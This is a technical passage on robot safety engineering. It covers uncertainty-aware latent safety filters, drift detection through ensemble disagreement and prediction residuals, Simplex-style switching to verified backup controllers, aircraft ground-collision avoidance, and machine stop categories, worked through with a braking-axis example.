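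A shortage of varied commands causes a related problem, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, studied with a simulated car that steers around an obstacle. In accident-free recordings, the steering commands close to the obstacle are all similar, because other commands would have caused a collision. The model therefore learns too little about the effect of steering differently. Suppose the real next state changes by at least m per unit of command, while the prediction changes by at most L. For a command at distance d from a recorded one, the prediction error is then at least

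(m − L)d − ε₀

where ε₀ is the error for the recorded command. With m = 1, L = 0.1, ε₀ = 0.02 and d = 0.5, the error is at least 0.43, but the prediction has moved by no more than 0.05 and still resembles the training data. In some of the car's states, the ensemble's disagreement even fell as the command moved further from the recorded ones. Yu and colleagues added a training penalty for models that respond too weakly to commands in well-recorded regions. They report better detection of unfamiliar commands in simulation and on a real mobile robot, though the penalty does not make predictions for those commands accurate.

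### Safety filters inside a world model

Some accidents, such as a spilled drink or a toppled tower of blocks, are hard to express as limits on joint positions but easy to see in a camera image. A latent safety filter handles these with three neural networks. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent state. A world model predicts the next latent state for a given command. A classifier, trained on recordings people have labelled safe or failed, gives each latent state a safety margin.

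The software then learns from sequences generated by the world model. It learns a safety value function, which gives the worst future margin under the best commands, and a fallback policy that selects those commands. While the robot is working, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed command. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the command for that step.

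An error in the world model therefore carries over into both the value function and the fallback policy. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their training data for a simulated car contained no drives into one of the forbidden zones. When the model had to predict such a drive, it predicted that the car would jump out of the zone to a safe place, so a value function trained on that sequence would rate the manoeuvre as safe.

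### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe that treats unfamiliar predictions as if they were accidents. It uses an ensemble of networks that each predict the next latent state as a normal distribution. Its uncertainty score u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predictions mixed together minus their average individual entropy. For two one-dimensional predictions with the same spread σ and centres a distance Δ apart, the version that UNISafe uses reduces to

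u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²))

If the centres coincide, u is 0 however noisy the predictions are. If they are two spreads apart, u is 0.38. The same gap between centres gives a lower u when the predicted noise is larger, which helps prevent ordinary randomness from triggering the filter.

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, the counting method used to get an error bound from 99 stops. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, so Seo and colleagues reduce each held-out recording to one number, a score that only a small chosen fraction of its steps exceed. They rank these numbers and choose a high one as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source as the recordings, this limits the chance that the filter will flag more than that fraction of its steps. The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar steps but does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the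 filter misses.

Finally, UNISafe replaces the classifier's margin with

min{ classifier's margin, κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. Any step with u above ε now has a negative margin and counts as a failure. Because the value function looks ahead, the filter can start to steer away before the robot reaches the unfamiliar region.

In one test with a simulated car, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones, even though its training data contained no failures. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, so the result depends heavily on good calibration.

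A harder simulated task required a Franka arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a latent safety filter that has no uncertainty estimate:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
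| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version measured uncertainty as the variance of the networks' average predictions, ignoring the noise. It had slightly fewer failures than the standard version but left more than three times as many tasks unfinished.

A real Franka arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When the team replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole filter. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances, and they note that predictions can be wrong even for familiar states. A worn joint would violate the assumption about disturbances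 but might not raise u.

### Disagreement over long predictions

The value function learns from long generated sequences, and disagreement becomes less reliable as a sequence gets longer. In the image-based world models that Berger and colleagues tested, the drift towards familiar latent states hid the growing error. They compared these models with an ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. When that ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement grew, so disagreement still served as a warning.

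Their image-based ensembles disagreed strongly at first when started from an unfamiliar state, but the disagreement soon fell to the level of a familiar start. When the model received a new observation at every step, its initially large position error shrank too. These results support using disagreement to judge the next step, but they are a reason to distrust low disagreement at the end of a 50-step plan. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models form their latent states, in which case a better uncertainty score alone would not fix the problem. They tested only one family of world models, and their evidence for the drift towards familiar states comes partly from inspecting plots.

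*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a failure in simulated driving that supports the same conclusion. A planner lost all ability to avoid obstacles once it had to rely on its world model instead of being given their coordinates. Disagreement among the models in its ensemble identified obstacles with an AUC of 0.52, about as well as guessing.

### When World Models Lie

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses observed errors instead of disagreement to decide how cautious a latent safety filter should be. At each step, the software encodes the new camera images and measures the distance, or residual, between the resulting latent state and the one the world model predicted. The filter then estimates how bad the next state could be if the next prediction were wrong by a similar amount.

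To decide what counts as a similar amount, they use adaptive conformal inference. The filter keeps a list of past errors and chooses a radius q that a fraction αₜ of them exceed. After each step it updates that fraction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the new error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set the target miss rate α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. One miss offsets four steps without a miss, so over time about one step in five is a miss.

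The update comes with a bound that does not require new errors to resemble old ones. Adding up T updates gives

final αₜ − 0.2 = 0.05 × (0.2T − number of misses)

If αₜ falls to 0 or below, the radius becomes infinite, so the next step cannot be a miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ reaches 1, the next step always counts as a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05, so the left side is never larger than 0.85 in size. Dividing by 0.05T gives

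|miss rate − 0.2| ≤ 17/T

The bound guarantees a miss rate between 10% and 30% after 170 steps, or about 11 seconds at 15 steps per second. For the first 21 steps, it allows any miss rate, even 100%.

The second part of the method is a pessimistic search. The software searches all latent states within the radius of the predicted one and uses the lowest safety value it finds. On the braking axis, for instance, suppose the predicted state is a speed of 1 m/s with 0.4 m left to the limit, which has a safety value of 0.122 m. If recent speed predictions have been wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the search would use the value at 1.1 m/s, which is 0.064 m. With a threshold of 0.1 m, the filter would now intervene.

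However, the value function is still based on the old brake. For a deceleration of 1 m/s², the true value of the predicted state is −0.1 m, so even the pessimistic figure is too high. The search allows for errors in the state but not for errors in the dynamics used to learn the values.

A very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so Cao and Bansal cap it at a value calibrated on earlier recordings. The filter starts with the radius at this cap and can reduce it as data arrive, so the filter is most cautious at the beginning.

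#### The slippery road

The first test used a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives at normal speed. In one zone, the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the map, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, because the networks all predicted the normal speed.

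A filter called ACoFi also failed. It adjusts its safety threshold when the value function disagrees with its own training target, but here the two agreed because both came from the same incorrect world model. The latent prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter widened its radius and steered the car away in time. This example illustrates the same weakness as the worn brake, but it doesn't measure a success rate.

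#### The simulated arm

In the second test, a simulated Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods. When they increased the errors by changing the world model's time step or giving it observations two or four steps old, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

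UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these changes, but it left many tasks unfinished. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, and the fallback policy took control each time, until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the policy that moved the globe had not learned to continue after an interruption. Stalling is usually better than breaking an object, but an operator may switch off a filter that stops the work too often.

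#### The 480 hardware runs

A real Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures in each of three conditions. The first used ordinary throws, the second jerked the tomato out of the pan, and the third delayed the images sent to the world model by ten steps (about 0.67 s). The team ran all 120 replays with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

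With ordinary throws, every filter prevented a substantial number of failures. With sudden jerks, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few, while the new filter and UNISafe, which flagged the jerk as an unfamiliar action, did well. With old images, UNISafe's disagreement stayed low in the run that Cao and Bansal show in detail, and even the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The replayed commands did not respond to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation. Each condition had only 20 failed recordings, so a filter that prevented all 20 failures might still miss about one in seven over many more trials.

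With the pessimistic search, the filter takes about 40 milliseconds to compute each step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. That still fits within the arm's 67-millisecond control cycle.

#### What the coverage bound covers

The filter becomes more cautious only after prediction errors appear, and Cao and Bansal state that it gives no formal safety guarantee. The cap on the radius also weakens the bound on misses. With the hardware settings, the theorem gives at least a 75% probability that the fraction of steps that are misses is at most 0.45 + 17/T. The theorem requires the new run to resemble the calibration recordings, which may not hold once the fallback policy makes movements that aren't in them.

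A miss only means that a prediction error exceeded the radius. Many misses can occur while the arm is far from any danger, and a single miss at the wrong moment can cause an accident, so the bound does not limit how often accidents happen. The measured latent state is also the output of a neural network, so a change in the body produces no residual if the encoder does not detect it.

### A monitor for a two-armed robot

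Residuals are not always a better warning signal than the model's own uncertainty. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared the two on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure is a dropped cable. They trained a world model only on successful runs. One monitor used the spread the model predicted for the next latent state, and another used the error between the prediction and the next observation.

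The monitor that used the spread recognised 95.1% of the failed runs and 87.9% of the normal ones, while the monitor that used the error recognised 87.5% and 88.3%. These percentages are averages over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, but the test contained only nine failed and seven normal runs. Each failed run therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the detection rate, and more data could easily change which monitor does better. The team set the threshold to allow false alarms in up to 15% of normal runs. Since a run lasted at most three minutes, a robot that worked all day at this setting would raise many false alarms.

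In one failed run, the robot started to pull on a cable that was already plugged in, and the predicted spread rose quickly before the cable fell. The spread also rose during harmless attempts to grip a cable, which were rare in the training data. It comes from a single network rather than an ensemble, so it does not separate noise from missing data.

Ward and colleagues also tested a simulated pushing task in which they halved or removed the friction. The predicted spread was generally higher than in normal runs. Their model takes recent observations as input, so a change in the motion can make that input unfamiliar. An uncertainty score can therefore detect some changes in the dynamics, but only after they have affected the motion. Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear and sensor drift also change the normal scores, so the thresholds may need recalibration.

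### Which changes each signal can detect

| Situation | Ensemble disagreement | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| A command or pose unlike the training data | Can rise before the robot acts | Appears after the robot acts |
| A worn brake or weak motor in a familiar movement | Usually stays low | Grows once the robot uses the part |
| Delayed camera images | Can stay low | Can rise while the robot moves |
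| A long plan based on a latent world model | Can fall although the error grows | Exists only for the steps already carried out |

The braking axis needs both signals. Before an approach with an unusually heavy load, the controller can calculate the ensemble's disagreement and slow down if it is high. During each stop, it can use the residuals to update the margin for the next one. Neither signal helps in time if the brake loses half its force between two ordinary approaches at full speed, so the axis still needs a brake test during the approach or a second brake.

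## Switching from the learned controller to a backup

Detecting drift only helps if the robot can then slow down or stop in time. Many engineers use the Simplex architecture for this. It has a capable main controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup that engineers trust, and decision logic that chooses which one drives the robot. On the braking axis, the main controller is the learned planner, and the backup is a rule that applies the brake fully until the carriage stops.

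As with ModelPlex, engineers have to prove that the backup and the decision logic work, but they don't have to prove that the planner does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller, which is convenient for a planner that keeps learning. Like the earlier proofs, this one holds only while the machine matches its model.

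### The recoverable set

The decision logic has to keep the robot inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the robot safe. It cannot wait until the next state would be unsafe, because a moving robot needs time and space to change course. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot brake hard enough to avoid the wall.

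The recoverable set of the axis contains the states in which the safety value V, calculated earlier, is not negative. For a speed v, a distance d to the limit and a deceleration of at least a, this means

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A stronger brake would enlarge the set. A worn brake shrinks it, even though the software stays the same.

For machines with too many state variables to calculate the set in advance, the decision logic can simulate the backup from the current state in every cycle and check that the simulated robot reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation is easier to adapt when the machine changes, because engineers can update its parameters instead of recomputing the set. But the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more sensitive its result can be to noise.

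### One control cycle

A Simplex controller repeats the following steps:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Ask the main controller for a command.
3. Predict every state the robot could reach before the backup could take effect, if the main controller keeps control for now.
4. If all those states are safe and recoverable, pass the main controller's command to the motors. Otherwise, pass the backup's command.

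The third step has to include all delays. Let t be the longest time that can pass between a measurement and the moment the brake takes hold, including the wait for the next cycle. If the carriage keeps its speed during this time, the main controller may stay in control only while

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

With a total delay of 0.2 s and a worst-case deceleration of 1 m/s², a carriage moving at 1 m/s needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m to stop. If the decision logic did not account for the delay and switched 0.5 m before the limit, the brake would engage with 0.3 m left and the carriage would stop 0.2 m past the limit.

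Even 0.7 m is not enough if the planner can accelerate the carriage during the delay. Accelerating from 1 m/s at 1 m/s², the carriage would travel 0.22 m in 0.2 s and reach 1.2 m/s, then need another 0.72 m to stop. It therefore needs 0.94 m in total, unless a separate device limits its speed to 1 m/s.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues) builds this worst case into a programming framework for mobile robots. Its decision logic runs once every Δ seconds and switches to the backup if any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of its safe region within 2Δ. The first Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the second covers the wait until the backup runs. The rule requires knowing only the range of commands the main controller can give, not how it works.

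### What the two controllers must not share

A backup can fail together with the main controller if both depend on the same faulty part, most obviously the self-model. If the decision logic uses the planner's old deceleration of 2 m/s², it calculates a switching distance of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 m. The switch then happens as programmed, but with the half-worn brake, the carriage has only 0.25 m left when the brake takes hold, so it crosses the limit at about 0.71 m/s and stops 0.25 m beyond it.

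The backup and the switching rule therefore need their own conservative body model. For the axis, this can be a single number, the lowest brake deceleration at which the axis may stay in service. That number also needs checking, for example with the short brake tests described earlier. If the deceleration falls to 0.8 m/s², the axis overshoots by 0.125 m after a switch at 0.7 m.

Sensors can cause the same problem. If the position sensor has slipped and shows 0.1 m more than the true distance, both controllers receive a reading of 0.7 m when only 0.6 m is left. With the worst-case brake, the carriage overshoots the limit by 0.1 m. A separate switch mounted on the rail, 0.7 m before the limit, would trigger at the right place whatever the position sensor showed.

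The backup also needs enough working actuators. Better decision logic cannot help if the only brake has failed. A second brake with its own power supply would help, provided the robot can decelerate at 1 m/s² using that brake alone. Similarly, an arm whose shoulder motor has failed cannot carry out a backup movement that relies on the shoulder.

Switching to a backup only helps if the computer runs it in time. Desai and colleagues simulated a drone for 104 hours, in which it flew about 1,500 km between random points in a model city. The backup took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In all 34 crashes, the decision logic had switched to the backup, but the computer ran it too late. SOTER's safety theorem assumes that the backup runs at least once every Δ seconds, which the ordinary operating system in the simulation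 did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tested one.

### Checking the backup in every cycle

Proving a backup safe is difficult for machines with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by checking a concrete escape plan in every cycle. The backup takes the main controller's proposed command and adds a sequence of further commands meant to bring the robot to safety. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence. If the robot stays safe throughout and can remain safe afterwards, the logic replaces the stored sequence with the new one. Otherwise, it keeps the stored one. Either way, it then sends the first command in the stored sequence to the motors and deletes that command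 from the sequence.

The safety proof is short. The robot starts with a safe sequence of commands. After it carries out the first command, the remaining commands are still safe from the new state, and the logic replaces them only with another safe sequence. The robot therefore always has a safe sequence, even if the main controller and the backup both produce bad commands or one of them stops responding. If a check takes too long, the logic abandons it and uses the stored sequence.

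Mehmood and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 12 robots that crossed a circle at the same time. The decision logic rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and all the robots reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

In a second simulation, groups of F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, but the team applied them to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet (53 m) of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

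With a margin of only half a foot, the method depends heavily on an accurate simulation. The check for the F-16s used the same aircraft model as the test, so its predictions were almost perfect. Real aircraft that turned slightly more slowly than predicted would have come closer than the limit.

The decision logic can allow for such errors by calculating a reachable set instead of a single path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven of the simulated robots, with small unknown disturbances to every position and speed at each step. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 0.3 s control step. The aircraft need more computing time. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated 15 of them one after another, it would cover only about 7 s of flight in each 2 s decision interval. A right-angle turn takes 30 s at 3 degrees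 per second, the strongest turn rate intended for the networks. If the check is too slow, the aircraft can still stay safe by following the stored plan, but the main controller is then replaced more often than necessary.

### Blending the commands

An abrupt switch can jolt the robot or interrupt its task. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead mix the two commands in proportions that depend on how close the system is to danger:

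command = (1 − λ) × main command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The software simulates the backup from the current state and takes the smallest margin it finds as the safety margin h, which works like a barrier function. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the main controller has nearly full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and only the backup acts.

On the braking axis, h could be the distance left beyond what the switching rule requires. With β = 20 per metre, λ is 0.02 when h is 0.2 m, 0.14 at 0.1 m and 0.55 at 0.03 m. The brake therefore starts gently before the carriage reaches the boundary, and a planner that slows down in response keeps most of its control.

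Singletary and colleagues tested the method in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, with a human pilot as the main controller. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between those altitudes while leaving the pilot partly in control. They report success in all 14 tests, which took five flights. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%.

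One of the 14 tests shows how a small model error can also affect the backup. The software had to keep the acceleration felt by the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. According to its simplified aircraft model, limiting the command to this range would also keep the aircraft within it. The real aircraft responded with a delay and exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues regard this as acceptable, and the pilot had asked for much more than 4 g. But if exceeding the limit had meant hitting a wall or breaking a weak wing, the engineers would have had to set the software's limit lower to leave room for the overshoot.

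### Returning control

After the backup takes over, a person or the system must determine when the main controller may resume. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched designs, which keep the backup in control until a stated release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the robot is back in the safe set. An unlatched design can switch back and forth rapidly if the main controller keeps steering the robot toward the same danger.

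Suppose the backup takes over on the braking axis with 0.7 m left, and the brake is in fact healthy and delivers 2 m/s². Braking begins with 0.5 m left. After 0.16 s, the carriage has slowed to 0.68 m/s and just satisfies the switching rule again. If the planner regains control at this point and holds that speed, the decision logic will switch back to the backup at the next check.

To prevent this, engineers can make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. For example, they can require enough distance for the planner to drive on at the present speed for another 0.5 s:

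d ≥ v(t + 0.5) + v²/(2a)

The carriage now has to slow to 0.32 m/s, which takes 0.34 s, but the planner can then hold that speed for at least half a second before the next takeover. If the brake decelerates the carriage at only 1 m/s², the carriage does not meet even the weaker condition until it has stopped. The rule therefore keeps a carriage with a weak brake under the backup's control for longer, even if nobody has diagnosed the wear.

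SOTER applies the same idea to all possible commands. It returns control to the main controller only when the robot is in a smaller region from which no command could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ, so the main controller keeps control for at least Δ. The backup has to bring the robot into the smaller region within a finite time, or the main controller might never get control back. The programmer chooses Δ and the smaller region. A long Δ makes the robot cautious, but a short one can cause more switches.

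The drone's battery protection uses widely separated conditions for switching to the backup and switching back. The backup lands the drone when the charge left after the commands that use the most power might not be enough for a safe landing. The main controller regains control only when the battery is more than 85% charged, so a small fluctuation in the battery reading cannot make the drone alternate between landing and flying on.

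Returning control to the main controller does not stop it from making the same mistake again. The Neural Simplex architecture therefore retrains a neural controller during operation after it proposes unsafe commands. Its developers tried this on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. Mehmood and colleagues note that designs with online retraining still require a backup that engineers have verified in advance. Retraining also doesn't correct the switching rule. If the brake has worn, the rule needs a new deceleration value, however well the planner has learned to avoid the old boundary.

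The reason for the takeover also determines when the planner can regain control. If the carriage came too close to the limit, the planner can resume once there is enough distance. If there was a drift alarm, more distance does not make the self-model accurate again, so the planner should not resume until somebody has found the cause or tested the new body model.

### A backup on fighter aircraft

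The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the climb starts with a 5 g pull, and the pilot can override the system.

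Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the developers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system gave top priority to doing no harm, then to not interfering with the pilot, and only then to preventing collisions. Avoiding interference matters because F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled them up too early would disrupt their work and might endanger other aircraft nearby. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

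Before the Air Force introduced the system, its research laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the recoveries were independent and representative of real emergencies, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2%. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

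Not everyone agrees on what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributed three F-22 rescues to the software, while Lockheed Martin was certain about only one. The Safety Center told the magazine that in two other cases, both over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. The totals also leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary takeovers, so they cannot be used to calculate its reliability in service.

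Auto GCAS is strong evidence that an automatic backup can work outside the laboratory, but it addresses a problem other than drift. Lockheed Martin describes its purpose as preventing crashes of undamaged aircraft. In these crashes the pilot fails, while the wings, engine and control surfaces still perform as the software expects. An F-16 that could no longer pull 5 g would need to begin its recovery earlier, just as the carriage with the worn brake has to brake earlier.

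### How much the backup costs

A common objection to conservative switching is that it makes a robot safe but useless. The safety proof for Black-Box Simplex does not rule this out, because it would also hold for decision logic that rejected every new command. Experiments are needed to measure how often the backup intervenes and how much it slows the robot down.

SOTER has the clearest measurements. In the 104 simulated hours, the main controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. In a shorter test in which the drone visited four points near obstacles, it took an average of 10 s with only the unsafe controller, 14 s with SOTER and 24 s with only the safe controller. The drone thus took 40% longer with SOTER than with the unsafe controller, but SOTER kept about 70% of the time that the unsafe controller saved over the safe one. The difference between the two tests suggests that how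 much performance a robot loses by switching depends heavily on how much time it spends close to danger.

A better decision rule can also reduce interference. In the test with four F-16s, the neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and changed their intended paths much less. A poorly matched filter can interfere far more, as UNISafe did in the simulated block task.

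On the braking axis, most of the cost comes from the assumed deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 s, the switching rule allows these speeds:

| Distance to the limit | Assuming 1 m/s² | Assuming 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.77 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.29 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

Close to the limit, the cautious assumption slows the axis by about a fifth. More than 0.7 m from the limit, the axis can still run at its normal speed of 1 m/s. If the planner takes the switching rule into account, it can slow the axis in advance and hardly ever trigger the backup. The engineers can recover most of the lost speed by adding a second brake that guarantees 2 m/s² by itself, or part of it by testing the existing brake often enough to justify assuming a minimum above 1 m/s².

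## Choosing a safe state for a moving machine

On the braking axis, the backup only has to stop the carriage. A carriage at rest on a level rail is in a safe state, meaning it can stay there without unacceptable risk to people or property. But a drone whose motors stop 10 m up hits the ground at 14 m/s. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine and check that the machine can still reach it despite the fault that triggered the backup.

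### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. In a Category 0 stop, the safety system immediately cuts the power to the motors. In a Category 1 stop, the controller brings the machine to rest under power, and the safety system then cuts the power. In a Category 2 stop, the power stays on after the machine comes to rest.

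A Category 0 stop works on the axis if a spring clamps the brake when the power goes off. Without such a brake, the carriage coasts. If friction on the 20 kg carriage is 4 N, it slows at 0.2 m/s² and rolls 2.5 m before stopping from 1 m/s.

A Category 1 stop can also depend on the self-model through the timer that cuts the power. Suppose the motor does the braking and the timer is set to 0.5 s, the time a stop from 1 m/s takes at 2 m/s². If the motor has lost half its braking force, the carriage is still moving at 0.5 m/s when the power goes off, and it coasts another 0.63 m. The safety system could instead wait until the speed sensor reads zero, but then a faulty sensor might keep the power on indefinitely. Engineers can combine the two by cutting the power when the sensor reads zero or when a longer timer runs out, whichever comes first.

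A Category 2 stop needs a working position sensor for as long as the stop lasts. If the sensor slips by 0.1 m while the controller is holding the carriage still, the controller drives the carriage 0.1 m to correct an error that doesn't exist. The standard accepts only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

### Which stop suits which machine

| Machine | If the power goes off at once | Usually safer | What the manoeuvre needs from the self-model |
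|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, empty | Joint brakes clamp, but the arm may leave its planned path | Category 1 | Braking torque and stopping distance of each joint |
| Arm holding a load | The load may sag, or the gripper may open | Category 1 with a gripper that holds without power, otherwise Category 2 | Mass of the load, grip force |
| Arm pressing on a person | The brakes keep the person trapped | Release the pressure, then stop | Place of contact, torque due to gravity |
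| Wheeled robot | It coasts or brakes hard, and may roll on a slope | Category 1 in a suitable place | Brake force, wheel speeds, height of the centre of mass |
| Drone | It falls | Land, then cut the power | Thrust, mass, battery charge |
| Walking robot | It falls | Sit or kneel, then cut the power | Masses, joint torques, foot positions, balance |

If an arm loses power before its brake clamps, the load it is holding can fall. With a brake that takes 0.1 s to clamp after the power goes off, a load hanging from a vertical axis falls about 5 cm and reaches nearly 1 m/s. A Category 1 stop prevents this by clamping the brake before cutting the power.

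If an arm is pressing on a person when it stops, it has to move again to release them. Suppose it pins a hand to a table with 100 N, and each millimetre of travel changes the force by 10 N. Locking the joints keeps the force at 100 N, while backing off by 1 cm removes it. But the software has to know where the contact is to back off in the right direction, and it can't always work that out from joint torques. The motors can instead carry only the arm's weight, so that the person can push it away. This needs an accurate model of gravity. If the model omits a 2 kg tool, the arm sinks onto the hand with a force of about 20 N.

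A wheeled robot can tip over if it brakes too hard. Let h be the height of its centre of mass and b the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. The rear wheels lift when the deceleration exceeds

a = g·b/h

With b = 0.3 m and h = 1 m, the limit is 2.9 m/s². If a tall load raises h to 1.5 m, the limit falls to 1.96 m/s². A stop at 2 m/s², which was safe without the load, then starts to tip the robot.

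Hovering is a drone's equivalent of a Category 2 stop, but it lasts only as long as the battery, so the drone has to land before the battery runs out. Landing also relies on thrust, so a drone with a damaged propeller may have to land sooner and more steeply than its original model predicts.

### A graded response

Most warnings don't justify a full stop. A robot can respond in steps, as long as each step fits the evidence and doesn't rely on the part suspected of being faulty.

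| Evidence | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High ensemble disagreement about the next movement | Slow down | Halving the axis's speed quarters its stopping distance |
| A small force that the model doesn't explain | Reduce force | Lower the torque limit until the cause is clear |
| Late or scattered position readings | Enlarge distances | Add 0.1 m for every 0.1 s of delay at 1 m/s |
| A lasting drift alarm for a part that the task needs | Abandon the task | Put the load down at the nearest suitable place and park |
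| A failed proof assumption, a missing sensor or contact with a person | Stop in the way that suits the machine | Apply the second brake |
| An unknown cause, or a possible injury | Call a person and stay put | Wait for an inspection before moving again |

More than one response may correct the same fault. If recent stops show that the brake may slow the carriage at only 1.4 m/s², the carriage can reduce its speed from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s and still start braking 0.3 m before the limit, or it can stay at 1 m/s and start braking 0.36 m before the limit. Both distances leave out delays.

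A mild response can also have a more sensitive alarm, because a false alarm does less harm. If a healthy axis stops once a minute and its errors are independent, the CUSUM monitor described earlier would raise a false alarm about every 13 hours with a threshold of h = 8, and about once in twelve years with h = 17. The engineers could use the lower threshold to slow the carriage and the higher one to take it out of service.

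The robot can skip steps when a fault requires it, as when a snapped cable calls for an immediate stop. Slowing down isn't always safer, since a walking robot that slows in mid-step can lose its balance, and a drone that flies home slowly may run out of charge.

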